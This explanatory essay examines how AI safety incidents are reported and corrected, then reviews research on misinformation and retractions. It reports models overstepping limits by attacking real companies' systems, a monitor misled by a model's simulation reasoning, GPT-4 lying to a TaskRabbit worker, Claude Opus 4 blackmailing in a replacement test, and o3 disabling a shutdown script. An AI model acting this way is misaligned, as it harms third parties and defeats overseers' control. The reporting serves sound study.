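The best evidence comes from replays in which Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had been driving the model's actions, weakening that belief should have changed them.

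When a line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's view of the situation did have some effect on its behavior, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another comparison looks more dramatic but is weaker evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of it real, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. But nobody had asked the model that question during the incident, and unlike the copies, it had been falsely told at the start that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the model reasonably relied on what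 it was told. Anthropic got more telling results when it interrupted the transcript at many points to ask about real-world harm. Mythos 5 admitted the possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after choosing its plan, but in only about 15% once it had pursued the plan for a while.

Opus 4.7 changed its behavior when told it lacked permission, but not when given evidence that the company was real, which it already accepted. In replays with the original transcript, it acted against the real system 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator prohibited it. Anthropic's July explanation, which attributed the behavior to a mistake about what was real, had never fitted this model well.

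Instructions mattered in the other incidents too. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The research model always gave up within four turns of losing its original target if it had a clear way to end the task without penalty. These results resemble the DeepMind team's, but they don't show that bad instructions fully explain Anthropic's problem, because a behaviour can depend on the prompt and still reflect a fault in the model. The models also did different things when their instructions were imperfect. Nothing in the shutdown test would have hurt anyone, while Mythos 5 had worked out that its plan would be an attack if the internet was real.

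It is much less certain that Mythos 5 privately knew better. Anthropic found hints of unspoken doubt using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but called this evidence weak because the tools can produce false descriptions. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Its researchers also relied heavily on other language models to classify the results, and sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

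Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training either. It did conclude, with reasonable confidence, that it had made a mistake in leaving some environments designed to teach appropriate limits out of Mythos 5's final training. A version trained with more of them scored better on a test of biased reasoning. The replays examined what influenced the model during the incident, while the training comparison examined how it became a model that would act that way. Further work could revise either explanation separately.

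Separately, Anthropic examined nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so an accidental connection cannot explain the model's actions.

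### New facts, and new mistakes

The list of incidents changed because Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they recorded a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

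That search is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts left after a first filter. In separate tests, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, also based on Claude, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's talk of a simulation had persuaded the monitor. The figure rose to about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. The wider search did find all four known incidents again, including this one, but it might have missed a subtler case.

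The September assessment gave a better explanation than the July post, but it also needed correcting within a day because it introduced two factual errors. Anthropic had written that the malicious package stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. On 10 September it changed these to less than an hour and one system. The July post had been right about the single company and close on the time, at "roughly one hour".

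### What the press and outside reviewers added

News reports did not always match Anthropic's explanation. On 31 July, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. Anthropic had described an open path to the internet, and had contrasted this with OpenAI's models, which had exploited a flaw to escape. "Broke out" suggests a model defeating its restraints, which no version of Anthropic's account supports.

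In September a new incident drew some attention away from the new explanation. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, led with the fourth break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out that one partner had built all four evaluations, and concluded that the problem lay in the evaluation supply chain "rather than four independent model failures". The shared partner explains why the internet was reachable each time, but not why Mythos 5 carried on after noticing signs that its targets were real, which is the behavior Anthropic had just revised its account to address.

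Both explanations come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its models. The revision has some credibility because it went against that interest. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's later review of Anthropic's August risk report is separate from that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked from the risk report alone, so their review cannot settle whether the September explanation is right.

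### "Lessons from a Chimp"

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute had warned about this kind of problem in 2025. *Lessons from a Chimp* compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes and had too readily attributed human traits to the animals, without a strong theory to test. They saw the same habits in work on scheming, and called for proper control conditions and more care with words that imply mental states.

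The complaint about anecdotes fits Palisade's work poorly, because Palisade reported counts over many runs and released its transcripts and code, which let outsiders rerun the test with other prompts. The complaint fits Anthropic's July post better, because Anthropic drew a tentative lesson about newer models from one run in which a model stopped. A company whose model has broken into somebody's systems cannot wait for a large sample before reporting it, but it can report the event without drawing a lesson from it.

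The complaint about controls applies to both cases. The most informative experiments, the DeepMind team's test with the shutdown notice at the end of the task and Anthropic's replays with altered evidence, came after the first announcements. Neither required new theory. Palisade could easily have moved the shutdown notice to the end of the task in its first round. Anthropic's replays took more work, and in July it was trying to publish within days of finding the incidents.

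One reader objected to Palisade's use of "sabotage" and "survival drive", and suggested neutral words such as "bug" or "error". Palisade replied that a wrong answer to a maths problem would be an ordinary malfunction, but that rewriting a shutdown program without being asked is a much more specific failure and should be described with a specific word. It added that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and mostly not one it found convincing. Palisade is right that "bug" would hide what happened. But "disabled the shutdown script" is as specific as "sabotaged" and implies nothing about motive, so it would have remained accurate whichever explanation proved correct.

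In Anthropic's July post, the phrase "Claude believed" served as an excuse and made the model seem less sinister, whereas critics of mental-state language usually worry that it makes models seem more sinister than they are. "Biased reasoning" is also a mental-state term, and METR or someone else may yet revise it. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 acted about as often after seeing signs of a real target does not depend on either phrase.

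## How qualifications and corrections get lost in retelling

Anyone who learned about the Claude break-ins from a news story in July 2026 needed a second story in September to learn that Anthropic had changed its explanation. They might never see the second story, or they might read it and go on thinking much as before. Psychologists study in the laboratory how beliefs persist after people read a correction. Whether a correction reaches people at all depends on what researchers, press officers, journalists and later writers choose to repeat, and most measurements of what they repeat come from medicine.

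A finding can lose its qualifications in retelling before anyone corrects it. Someone who hears that a model misbehaved, but not that the scenario was fictional, believes something the evaluators did not report, even if their report needs no correction.

### From the journal article to the news

Much of the overstatement in science news is already in the press releases journalists receive, though journalists often get the blame. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, comparing each with the journal article behind it and with any news coverage, 668 stories in all.

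They looked for more direct advice and stronger causal claims than the article contained. When the research was on animals, cells or simulations, they also looked for conclusions about people that went further than the article's. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. A statement that wine "is associated with" cancer ranked below one that it "might increase" the risk, and a statement that it "increases" the risk ranked highest.

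| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the press release did | News stories containing it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists sometimes exaggerated when the press release had not, but not often. The comparison does not prove that press releases caused the other exaggeration in the news, because some studies may be easy to exaggerate, and a press officer and a journalist could each do so independently. However, most science news starts from press releases, and scientists usually approve them, so Sumner and colleagues held scientists mostly responsible.

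Exaggeration did not seem to increase publicity much. Of the press releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Caveats were rare, and the press releases that attached one to a causal claim got slightly more coverage, if anything. The numbers were small, and press officers may have added caveats mainly when they were already sure of interest. Still, the results don't support the common fear that caveats put journalists off. Press offices can also change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) later reported fewer overstated causal claims.

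AI developers rarely publish evaluations in journals, so the comparison with health research is loose. But launch posts and social media threads summarize system cards much as press releases summarize journal articles, and news coverage is unlikely to include a qualification that they omit. METR's short summary of its developer trial omitted qualifications in this way.

### How newspapers treat first findings

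Overstatement would matter less if newspapers returned to a story when the evidence changed. Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) checked whether they do, in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*. They started with 4,723 studies that linked a disease to a possible cause or marker, such as a gene or a habit. Other researchers had since grouped these studies by question and combined their results in meta-analyses, so the team could look up which early findings had held up and search a newspaper archive for coverage of each one.

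Newspapers covered 13.1% of the studies that were the first on their question and 2.4% of the later ones. All 53 of the first studies they covered had found an effect, and they covered none of the 174 first studies that had found no effect.

The meta-analyses failed to confirm 35 of the 53 studies. Newspapers had published 234 articles about those 35, but only four articles reported that a finding had failed, and all four were about the same gene, which supposedly made people more prone to depression after stressful events. Newspapers had run 50 articles on the original study of that gene. For the other 34 findings, the search found no report of a refutation. In one case, three newspapers covered a new study of attention deficit disorder whose result contradicted that of an earlier study. Two of the three had also covered the earlier study, but none mentioned the contradiction.

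Four out of 234 is probably an undercount. The team searched only the month after each study came out and left out news agencies, so it would have missed a feature article that looked back on a failed theory a year later. The team counted a finding as unconfirmed if the meta-analysis found no effect or an opposite one, or if the first study had reported an effect more than twice as large as the pooled estimate. Some of the 35 claims were therefore exaggerated rather than baseless.

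These habits suit AI evaluations poorly, because a correction often comes without a new event to report. It may only shorten a model's time horizon or give a less flattering account of its reasoning, and in medicine hardly anyone printed that kind of news. Anthropic's September account of the break-ins did get coverage, but it also reported a new break-in.

### Attention before and after a retraction

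A retraction is the strongest correction a journal can issue, but it often comes after the public has lost interest. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) tracked online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers and matched each with five others from the same journal that had similar publication dates, numbers of authors and author citation records. In the six months after publication, the papers that were later retracted got more mentions than their matches on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia. This may be because exciting mistakes attract attention, or because mistakes are more likely to be found in papers that get more attention.

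Little of this attention was left by the time of the retraction. 80.2% of the papers got no mentions in the two months before it. Most papers get few mentions at any time, which explains part of that figure. But average mentions of the retracted papers had also fallen to about the level of their matches, and the retraction did not speed up the decline. A burst of discussion followed, mostly about the retraction itself. Peng and colleagues concluded that retraction is not an effective way to reduce online attention to a flawed paper.

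Retractions are slow, though. In *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021) found a median delay of 457 days between publication and retraction. By contrast, METR corrected its curve-fitting 11 days after adding Claude Opus 4.6 to its results page, and Anthropic revised its main explanation of the break-ins within six weeks. Peng and colleagues found that when a paper was retracted more than seven months after publication, a very small share of its mentions came in the last month before retraction. These timings suggest that people may still be discussing an AI developer's original claim if the developer corrects it within weeks, although neither study looked at AI evaluations.

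Serghiou and colleagues also compared attention to retracted papers with attention to their retraction notices. Among 168 widely discussed papers, 156 got more attention than their notices. This is partly because the papers were selected for their popularity, which makes their notices likely to look unpopular by comparison. Across all 3,097 papers, the paper got more attention in 1,056 cases and the notice in 1,016. But the popular papers are the ones many people have heard of, and ten of their notices got no attention.

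Memon, West and O'Connor (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, which tested a prediction from a computer model of gossip about science. Each simulated person starts out unaware of a false claim, may hear it from a neighbour, and may later hear from another neighbour that it has been retracted. Only people who already believe the claim can learn of the retraction, on the assumption that nobody passes a retraction on to someone who has never heard the claim. People also stop sharing after a while. An early retraction therefore has few people to spread it and can stop circulating while the claim is still spreading, whereas the retraction of a widely known claim travels further.

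The team tested this on real retractions by matching 5,256 retracted papers with other papers of the same year, journal, field and citation count. Relative to their matches, highly cited papers lost more citations in the five years after retraction than less cited papers did. Their percentage drop was also generally larger, though the difference between papers with 9 to 30 citations and those with more than 30 was not statistically significant. Retractions of highly cited papers also got more attention online.

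This is compatible with the other two studies, because the retraction of a famous paper can get more attention than the retraction of an obscure one and still get much less than the paper itself did. The audiences also differ. A scientist who wants to cite a paper has a reason to look it up again and may then see the retraction notice, but a newspaper reader has no such reason.

The model implies that delaying a retraction makes it more effective, but Memon and colleagues warn that the model is too simple to guide real scientific communities. It also counts only what people believe at the end, not what they do in the meantime. If a government is about to act on a mistaken evaluation, waiting until more people have heard the mistake would be a bad way to correct it.

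These counts don't show why people keep repeating a claim after it has been corrected. After the journal *JAMA Pediatrics* retracted a study of school lunches, Serghiou and colleagues found 743 tweets that mentioned it without criticism. All but one were retweets of a single sentence, which suggested that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies. The people who retweeted it may not have known about the retraction, or may have known and not cared. A more prominent notice would help only with those who didn't know, while the others would need a more convincing one.

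### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

The system card that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023 briefly described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 had messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

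The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* has the transcript, which is less dramatic:

- The prompt told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human. The human was to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves the puzzles for a fee. The researchers supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it.
- GPT-4 could not use a browser. A researcher typed and clicked on its behalf, and described the screen to it in text.
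- The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed to delegate this to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that line with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to the worker.
- The worker solved the CAPTCHA from a screenshot, and a second one appeared. Only then did the worker ask about robots. GPT-4 reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and did so.
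- The worker sent a second answer. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but by the time it returned to the login page the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test there.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. Nobody had told it to hide that it was an AI, so people can accurately cite the test as an example of a model deceiving a person to get something done. The transcript does not support claims that GPT-4 thought of hiring a person, worked alone, or got past the CAPTCHA.

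OpenAI's short account already left out much of this. It included the conversation but not the instruction to hire someone or the researcher's hint. Joseph Cox, reporting for Vice, quoted its last line, "The human then provides the results." That is true, but a reader would naturally assume the results worked. A journalist who repeated OpenAI's account accurately would still have misled readers, much as in the health research.

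Later versions of the story went further. The title of the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4 Reportedly Posed as Blind Person to Convince Human to Complete CAPTCHA* implies that GPT-4 got help by pretending to be blind. In the transcript, the worker had already opened an account and solved one CAPTCHA before GPT-4 said anything about its eyesight. In an essay passage reproduced in apicciano's *Yuval Noah Harari asks*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described the episode as a test of whether GPT-4 could "manipulate a human in order to achieve its goal". Another reprint, ISPR's *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024), includes his conclusion that "the human was duped" and that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a theory of mind, the ability to work out how things look to somebody else.

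The story then entered the research literature. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a paper on human responsibility for AI, treats the test as an experimental demonstration of generality and agency. It mentions that GPT-4 was following a suggestion but still infers agency from how GPT-4 carried out the task. Its description of the test cites OpenAI's report and a 2023 update from METR, not the transcript.

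The transcript works as a correction because it narrows what people can claim from the test. Its main problem seems to have been that too few people saw it. The Alignment Research Center released it as a separate document, after the excerpt had received "more attention than we anticipated", and people who wanted to cite the test could still find OpenAI's version. Nothing in these retellings shows that Harari or the others read the transcript and rejected it.

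### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic gave more of the details in the system card it released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the passage on his blog. Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. It made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

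Anthropic also built the test so that the model could realistically only accept being replaced or attempt blackmail (Fortune, 2025). The 84% is therefore the rate in one version of a scenario designed to bring out the behaviour. It is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail people in ordinary use, where this combination of circumstances would be rare.

The headlines left out most of this. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) at least described a capability. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* described an attempt to blackmail real people, and The Decoder's headline described the blackmail as having already happened: "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced". PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline without the scenario and presented it as something Claude "will" do.

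The articles were more careful than their headlines. Axios mentioned that the emails were fictional, Ynetnews that the company was, and The Decoder that the threats were simulated. PC Gamer told readers that the 84% needed context. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* even included the instruction about long-term consequences and the condition attached to the 84%. So the qualifications usually made it from the system card into the article, but not into the headline. Somebody who saw only the headline, or a post that repeated it, could reasonably have concluded that a real engineer had received a threat.

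Adding "in a test" would have helped. The phrase fits in any headline and rules out the worst misunderstanding, though readers still wouldn't know how artificial the test was.

Social posts can lose qualifications in the same way. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) quoted Palisade's post about o3 sabotaging a shutdown mechanism without mentioning that this had happened in 7 of 100 runs. A reader could easily have thought that o3 normally did this.

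### The backlash against Anthropic

Goldman described heavy criticism on social media of Anthropic, which had published the results. Much of it was about a different test, in which Claude had reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. Some people said the findings made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman worried that this reaction would lead other developers to disclose less.

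The researcher David Manheim, quoted by thezvi in *Claude 4 You*, argued that if only one car company counted the people its cars killed and injured, it would look "monstrously unsafe", even though it would also have the clearest incentive to improve. The comparison fits the blackmail result quite well. Most of the models in Anthropic's later blackmail experiment behaved the same way, but in May 2025 a newspaper reader would have associated the behaviour only with Claude.

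It is harder to tell whether the backlash made anyone publish less. Goldman pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April, and that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Both happened before the Claude headlines, so the backlash cannot have caused them. Anthropic continued to disclose embarrassing results, including the break-ins of 2026. But decisions not to publish leave little trace, so these few cases cannot show how many results companies withheld.

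## How a corrected claim keeps influencing judgement

In laboratory experiments, psychologists show people a correction soon after the original claim and often check that they remember the correction. Many participants still use the claim when they reason about what happened.

The remedy depends on why a corrected claim still influences someone's judgement. Somebody who has forgotten the correction needs a reminder, but a reminder does little for somebody who remembers it and doesn't believe it.

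### The warehouse fire

In the best-known experiment, from 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave American students a booklet of short messages about a warehouse fire. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe the procedure closely in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* because they set out to repeat it. The students read at their own pace, as if reading a newspaper, and knew that questions would follow.

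Early on, participants learned that the fire might have started with a short circuit in a closet. In the sixth message, they read that the closet had reportedly held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In the thirteenth, a police investigator reported that the closet had been empty.

Some of the questions tested memory for facts, such as what business the firm was in, and others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. The question about the explosions doesn't mention the closet's contents, so a student who answers "exploding gas cylinders" has repeated the corrected claim unprompted. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, ran the task online and gave one point for every answer that blamed the paint or gas. An answer that only mentioned "a lot of flammable things" got no points.

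A score of, say, two out of six means little without a comparison. Researchers use up to three groups, who read the same story except for two messages:

| Group | Sixth message | Thirteenth message |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Paint and gas were in the closet | The closet was empty |
| Uncorrected | Paint and gas were in the closet | Two injured firefighters have left hospital |
| Never exposed | The closet was empty | Two injured firefighters have left hospital |

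A correction usually reduces belief in a claim substantially but leaves some behind. The reduction is called the correction effect, and it is measured by comparing readers who saw the correction with readers who saw only the claim. Comparing corrected readers with people who never saw the claim shows how much belief remains, which is called the persistence effect.

In Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the readers who saw the correction referred to the paint and gas much more often than the other group. The gap was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Laurent and colleagues found the effect again in 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers instead of writing their own.

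A fair comparison group is hard to find. People who have read only about a fire in a closet may guess at chemicals anyway. In a later experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers gave some readers the correction without the original claim, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. These readers blamed the paint and gas as often as people who had read the claim first. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that merely naming the materials had influenced them. Laurent and colleagues objected that the correction could just as well have worked completely in both groups. The experiment cannot settle this, because everyone in it had read about paint and gas. The question matters in practice because some people first hear of a claim from the report that corrects it.

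### Four explanations

According to the model-updating account, readers build a connected mental model of what happened and why, and a correction changes only part of it. The paint and gas explain the explosions, the fumes and the speed of the fire. Without them, those facts have no cause, and a reader may prefer a complete explanation that contains a mistake to a correct one with a gap. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert tested the account's prediction that a discredited claim has more influence if it supplied a cause than if the story merely mentioned it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) lists several studies in which claims persisted more strongly when they were central to the causal story. Claims also persisted less when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson.

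In the retrieval-failure account, the problem arises later, when the reader makes a judgement. The reader has stored both the claim and the correction, but a question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes effort. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes an asymmetry that would make this worse, since recalling the correction also brings back the claim, but people can recall the claim on its own.

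Losing an explanation may also be unpleasant. In one series of experiments, corrections caused more discomfort when the false claim had suited people's attitudes, and people who felt more discomfort continued to believe the claim more strongly. Changing how participants interpreted the discomfort affected how much they continued to believe the claim, so discomfort is probably one cause of continued belief. This is compatible with the model-updating account, because the discomfort may come from a gap in the story.

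A reader may also not believe the correction. *Belief Updating with Misinformation* (Wittrock, Strobel and Tsakas, 2023) cites an experiment in which most participants did not. This is different from forgetting or failing to update a mental model. Readers may be wrong to distrust the correction's source, but if they are right, it is reasonable for them to keep some belief in the original claim.

### A direct test of the mental model

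Most evidence for the model-updating account has been indirect, because researchers inferred the mental model from people's final answers. Hey and colleagues tried to measure the model while people were still reading. Their 435 participants, aged 18 to 32 and recruited in the UK, read about a waterworks that stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. One reporter accused a pharmaceutical company of dumping chemical waste. Later, another reporter said there was no evidence of this and that the company's factory met all standards.

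After each of these statements, participants answered nine questions about the situation, such as how risky the water was to drink. They answered most of the questions in their own words, and trained raters scored how far each of these answers agreed with the accusation. About 45 minutes later, after some arithmetic and an excerpt from *The Great Gatsby*, participants rated six statements, including one about whether the company should take responsibility.

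Each reporter was either a journalist with an example of accurate past work or a blogger with an example of misleading work. Half the participants learned this just before reading the reporter's statement, and the rest only after answering the nine questions about it. If people judge from a mental model that they build while reading, information about the source should have little effect once the model is finished. If they instead recall the claim and the correction later and weigh them against each other, information about the source should still affect their final ratings, because everyone had it long before giving them.

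When participants knew about the sources in advance, a credible accuser strengthened the accusation's lasting influence and a credible corrector weakened it by about the same amount (standardised effects of 0.35 and −0.32, where 0 is no effect). When they learned about the sources only afterwards, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. In both halves of the experiment, participants who still relied on the accusation in their answers after the correction also agreed with it more at the end.

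This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine questions and the final ratings measure much the same thing and should correlate whatever the cause. Hey and colleagues reply that the correlation was only moderate, at 0.57. The timing result is still more convincing, because they assigned the timing at random.

That result counts against the idea that people weigh their sources when they make a judgement. It doesn't show whether people forget corrections, because the delayed information was the description of the reporter, not the correction. Everyone read both the accusation and the correction, so the experiment explains why belief persisted more in some people than in others but doesn't measure the persistence effect itself.

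Some of the findings didn't fit the model-updating account. Among people who knew the sources in advance, the model measured before the correction predicted final judgements about as well as the one measured after it, so the old model had apparently remained available alongside the new one. The corrector's credibility also had an effect that did not pass through the measured model. Hey and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone cannot explain their results, but that the model-updating account needs additions too.

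Participants who knew nothing yet about the accuser believed the accusation about as much as those who knew the accuser had a good record. If that holds more generally, readers may at first believe a social media thread from an unfamiliar evaluator more than is warranted, and may not revise their view when they look up the evaluator later. A perfectly rational reader would believe an accusation less after learning that the accuser is unreliable, no matter when they learned it.

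### When persistence is not a mistake

Even a perfectly rational reader can keep some belief in a retracted claim, though, as an invented example shows. A reader thinks there is a 0.20 probability that a certain AI model deliberately hides its abilities during tests. A laboratory then publishes a set of transcripts that would be eight times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by eight:

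- Odds before the evidence: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Odds after it: 0.25 × 8 = 2
- Probability after it: 2 / (1 + 2) = 0.67

The laboratory now withdraws the transcripts and blames a fault in its logging software. The reader thinks there is a 70% chance that this retraction is sound. If it is, the transcripts show nothing and the probability should go back to 0.20. If it isn't, the evidence stands and the probability should stay at 0.67. Weighting the two gives:

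0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.34

The reader ends 14 percentage points above the starting point without making any error of reasoning. An experimenter who compared this reader with someone who never saw the transcripts would record a persistence effect. If the reader were 95% sure of the retraction, the final figure would be 0.22, still slightly above the starting point.

The calculation assumes that an unsound retraction is no more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A reader might suspect that the laboratory is more likely to suppress a true finding than a false one, perhaps to please a client. An unsound retraction would then be evidence for the claim, and the reader's final probability should be above 0.34.

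How people choose which evidence to withdraw also affects how much weight the rest deserves. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) shows that if people withdraw only what they already know to be worthless, the remaining evidence deserves more weight. Suppose a laboratory has two suspicious transcripts, looks for a faulty one, and withdraws it. The other transcript is now a little more credible, because it too could have been the faulty one. The same reasoning applies to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with three doors, which most people get wrong.

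Many experiments with stories cannot separate mistakes from reasonable doubt, because nobody can say exactly how far a reader ought to trust a fictional police investigator.

### Withdrawn signals without a story

Gonçalves and colleagues avoided this problem by using coloured balls. A box holds one "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and four "noise balls", two of each colour. The computer draws a ball, shows its colour and puts it back, without revealing whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. Participants estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow, and earn more on average if they are accurate.

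After one yellow draw, the right answer is a 60% chance that the truth ball is yellow, because three of the five balls are yellow if the truth ball is yellow and only two are if it is blue. A blue draw brings the answer back to 50%. If the computer then reveals that the blue draw was a noise ball, the right answer returns to 60%, as if that draw had never happened. Another yellow draw would also have brought it to 60%, so the retraction carries the same information as another yellow draw.

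A new draw moved people's estimates by 7.4 percentage points on average, while an equivalent retraction of an earlier draw moved them only about half as much. After a retraction, their estimates remained 3.2 points away from those they gave when the withdrawn draw had never appeared.

The task had no story in which a retraction could leave a gap, and it gave participants no obvious reason to be upset or suspicious. Participants could also see the earlier draws on the screen, so they didn't have to remember them. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that retractions are harder to use than draws. A yellow ball is evidence by itself, but to use the message "that draw was noise", people have to work out what the draw had implied and reverse it. In line with this, participants took longer over retractions, were less accurate, and gave more variable answers. They did better when the computer withdrew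 the most recent draw, since they only had to return to their previous estimate. They also responded less to new draws that came after a retraction.

Wittrock and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different result. Across 985 retractions, people returned correctly to their earlier estimate in 32%, moved back too little in 34%, and moved back too far in 34%. The average error was 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The results may differ partly because Wittrock and colleagues always withdrew the latest draw, the case that participants in the other experiment found easiest.

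People who had reacted too strongly to a draw tended to keep some of its influence after the retraction, while people who had reacted too weakly tended to overcorrect and end up below where they started. After several retractions in a row, estimates were more spread out than when people knew from the start which draws were worthless. The average opinion can therefore be right after a correction even if most individuals are wrong.

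These experiments show that people can mishandle a retraction even when they have no reason to doubt it. But the effect in the coloured-ball task was only a few percentage points, which is too small to account for the larger effect in the original warehouse experiment. Causal stories, memory or distrust probably explain much of the difference.

### Claims about a person

A claim that a model is deceptive or wants to survive is more like a claim about a person's character than a claim about an event such as a fire. Evidence is mixed on whether claims about people keep influencing judgement after they are retracted.

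In *Did he or didn't he*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 participants each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them trivial. One was a damaging claim, either that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, that he kicked his dog in the head, or that he cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree. Some participants read a retraction six statements later. At the end, all participants rated how likeable John was and answered questions that gave them a chance to use the claim.

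Only the story about the dog clearly continued to damage John's likeability after it was retracted. The retraction undid about four-fifths of the damage, but the remainder was statistically significant. Retracting the claim about the affair also undid about four-fifths of the damage, but that claim had done less damage in the first place, so the remainder was not statistically significant. None of the damage from the story about the tree remained. Taken together, the three experiments showed no clear persistence, but Mickelberg and colleagues could not rule out a more than negligible effect in the two experiments without clear persistence. The effect may be small, or it may depend on the claim.

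Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found a much steadier effect. They showed people invented social media posts about fictional candidates. Some candidates were accused of misconduct and then cleared by a factual refutation, some were only accused, and some were never accused. In two experiments, with 437 and 517 people in the main analyses, participants gave lower ratings to candidates who had been accused and then cleared than to those who had never been accused, both immediately and about half an hour later. In the second experiment, the gap was still there after two days and had not shrunk noticeably since the half-hour test.

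Poorer memory for the refutations doesn't seem to fully explain why cleared candidates got lower ratings. Participants did remember the accusations better, but Cohen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only candidates whose posts the participant had identified correctly in a memory test. The cleared candidates still got lower ratings, even after two days. When participants instead had to choose between two candidates, the same analysis was inconclusive, with data from only 49 people in the second experiment.

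So people can recognise a refutation and still rate the candidate lower. This rules out the simplest retrieval-failure account, in which people have forgotten the refutation entirely. But recognising a post on screen is easier than recalling it unprompted, so participants may still have failed to retrieve the refutation while rating the candidate.

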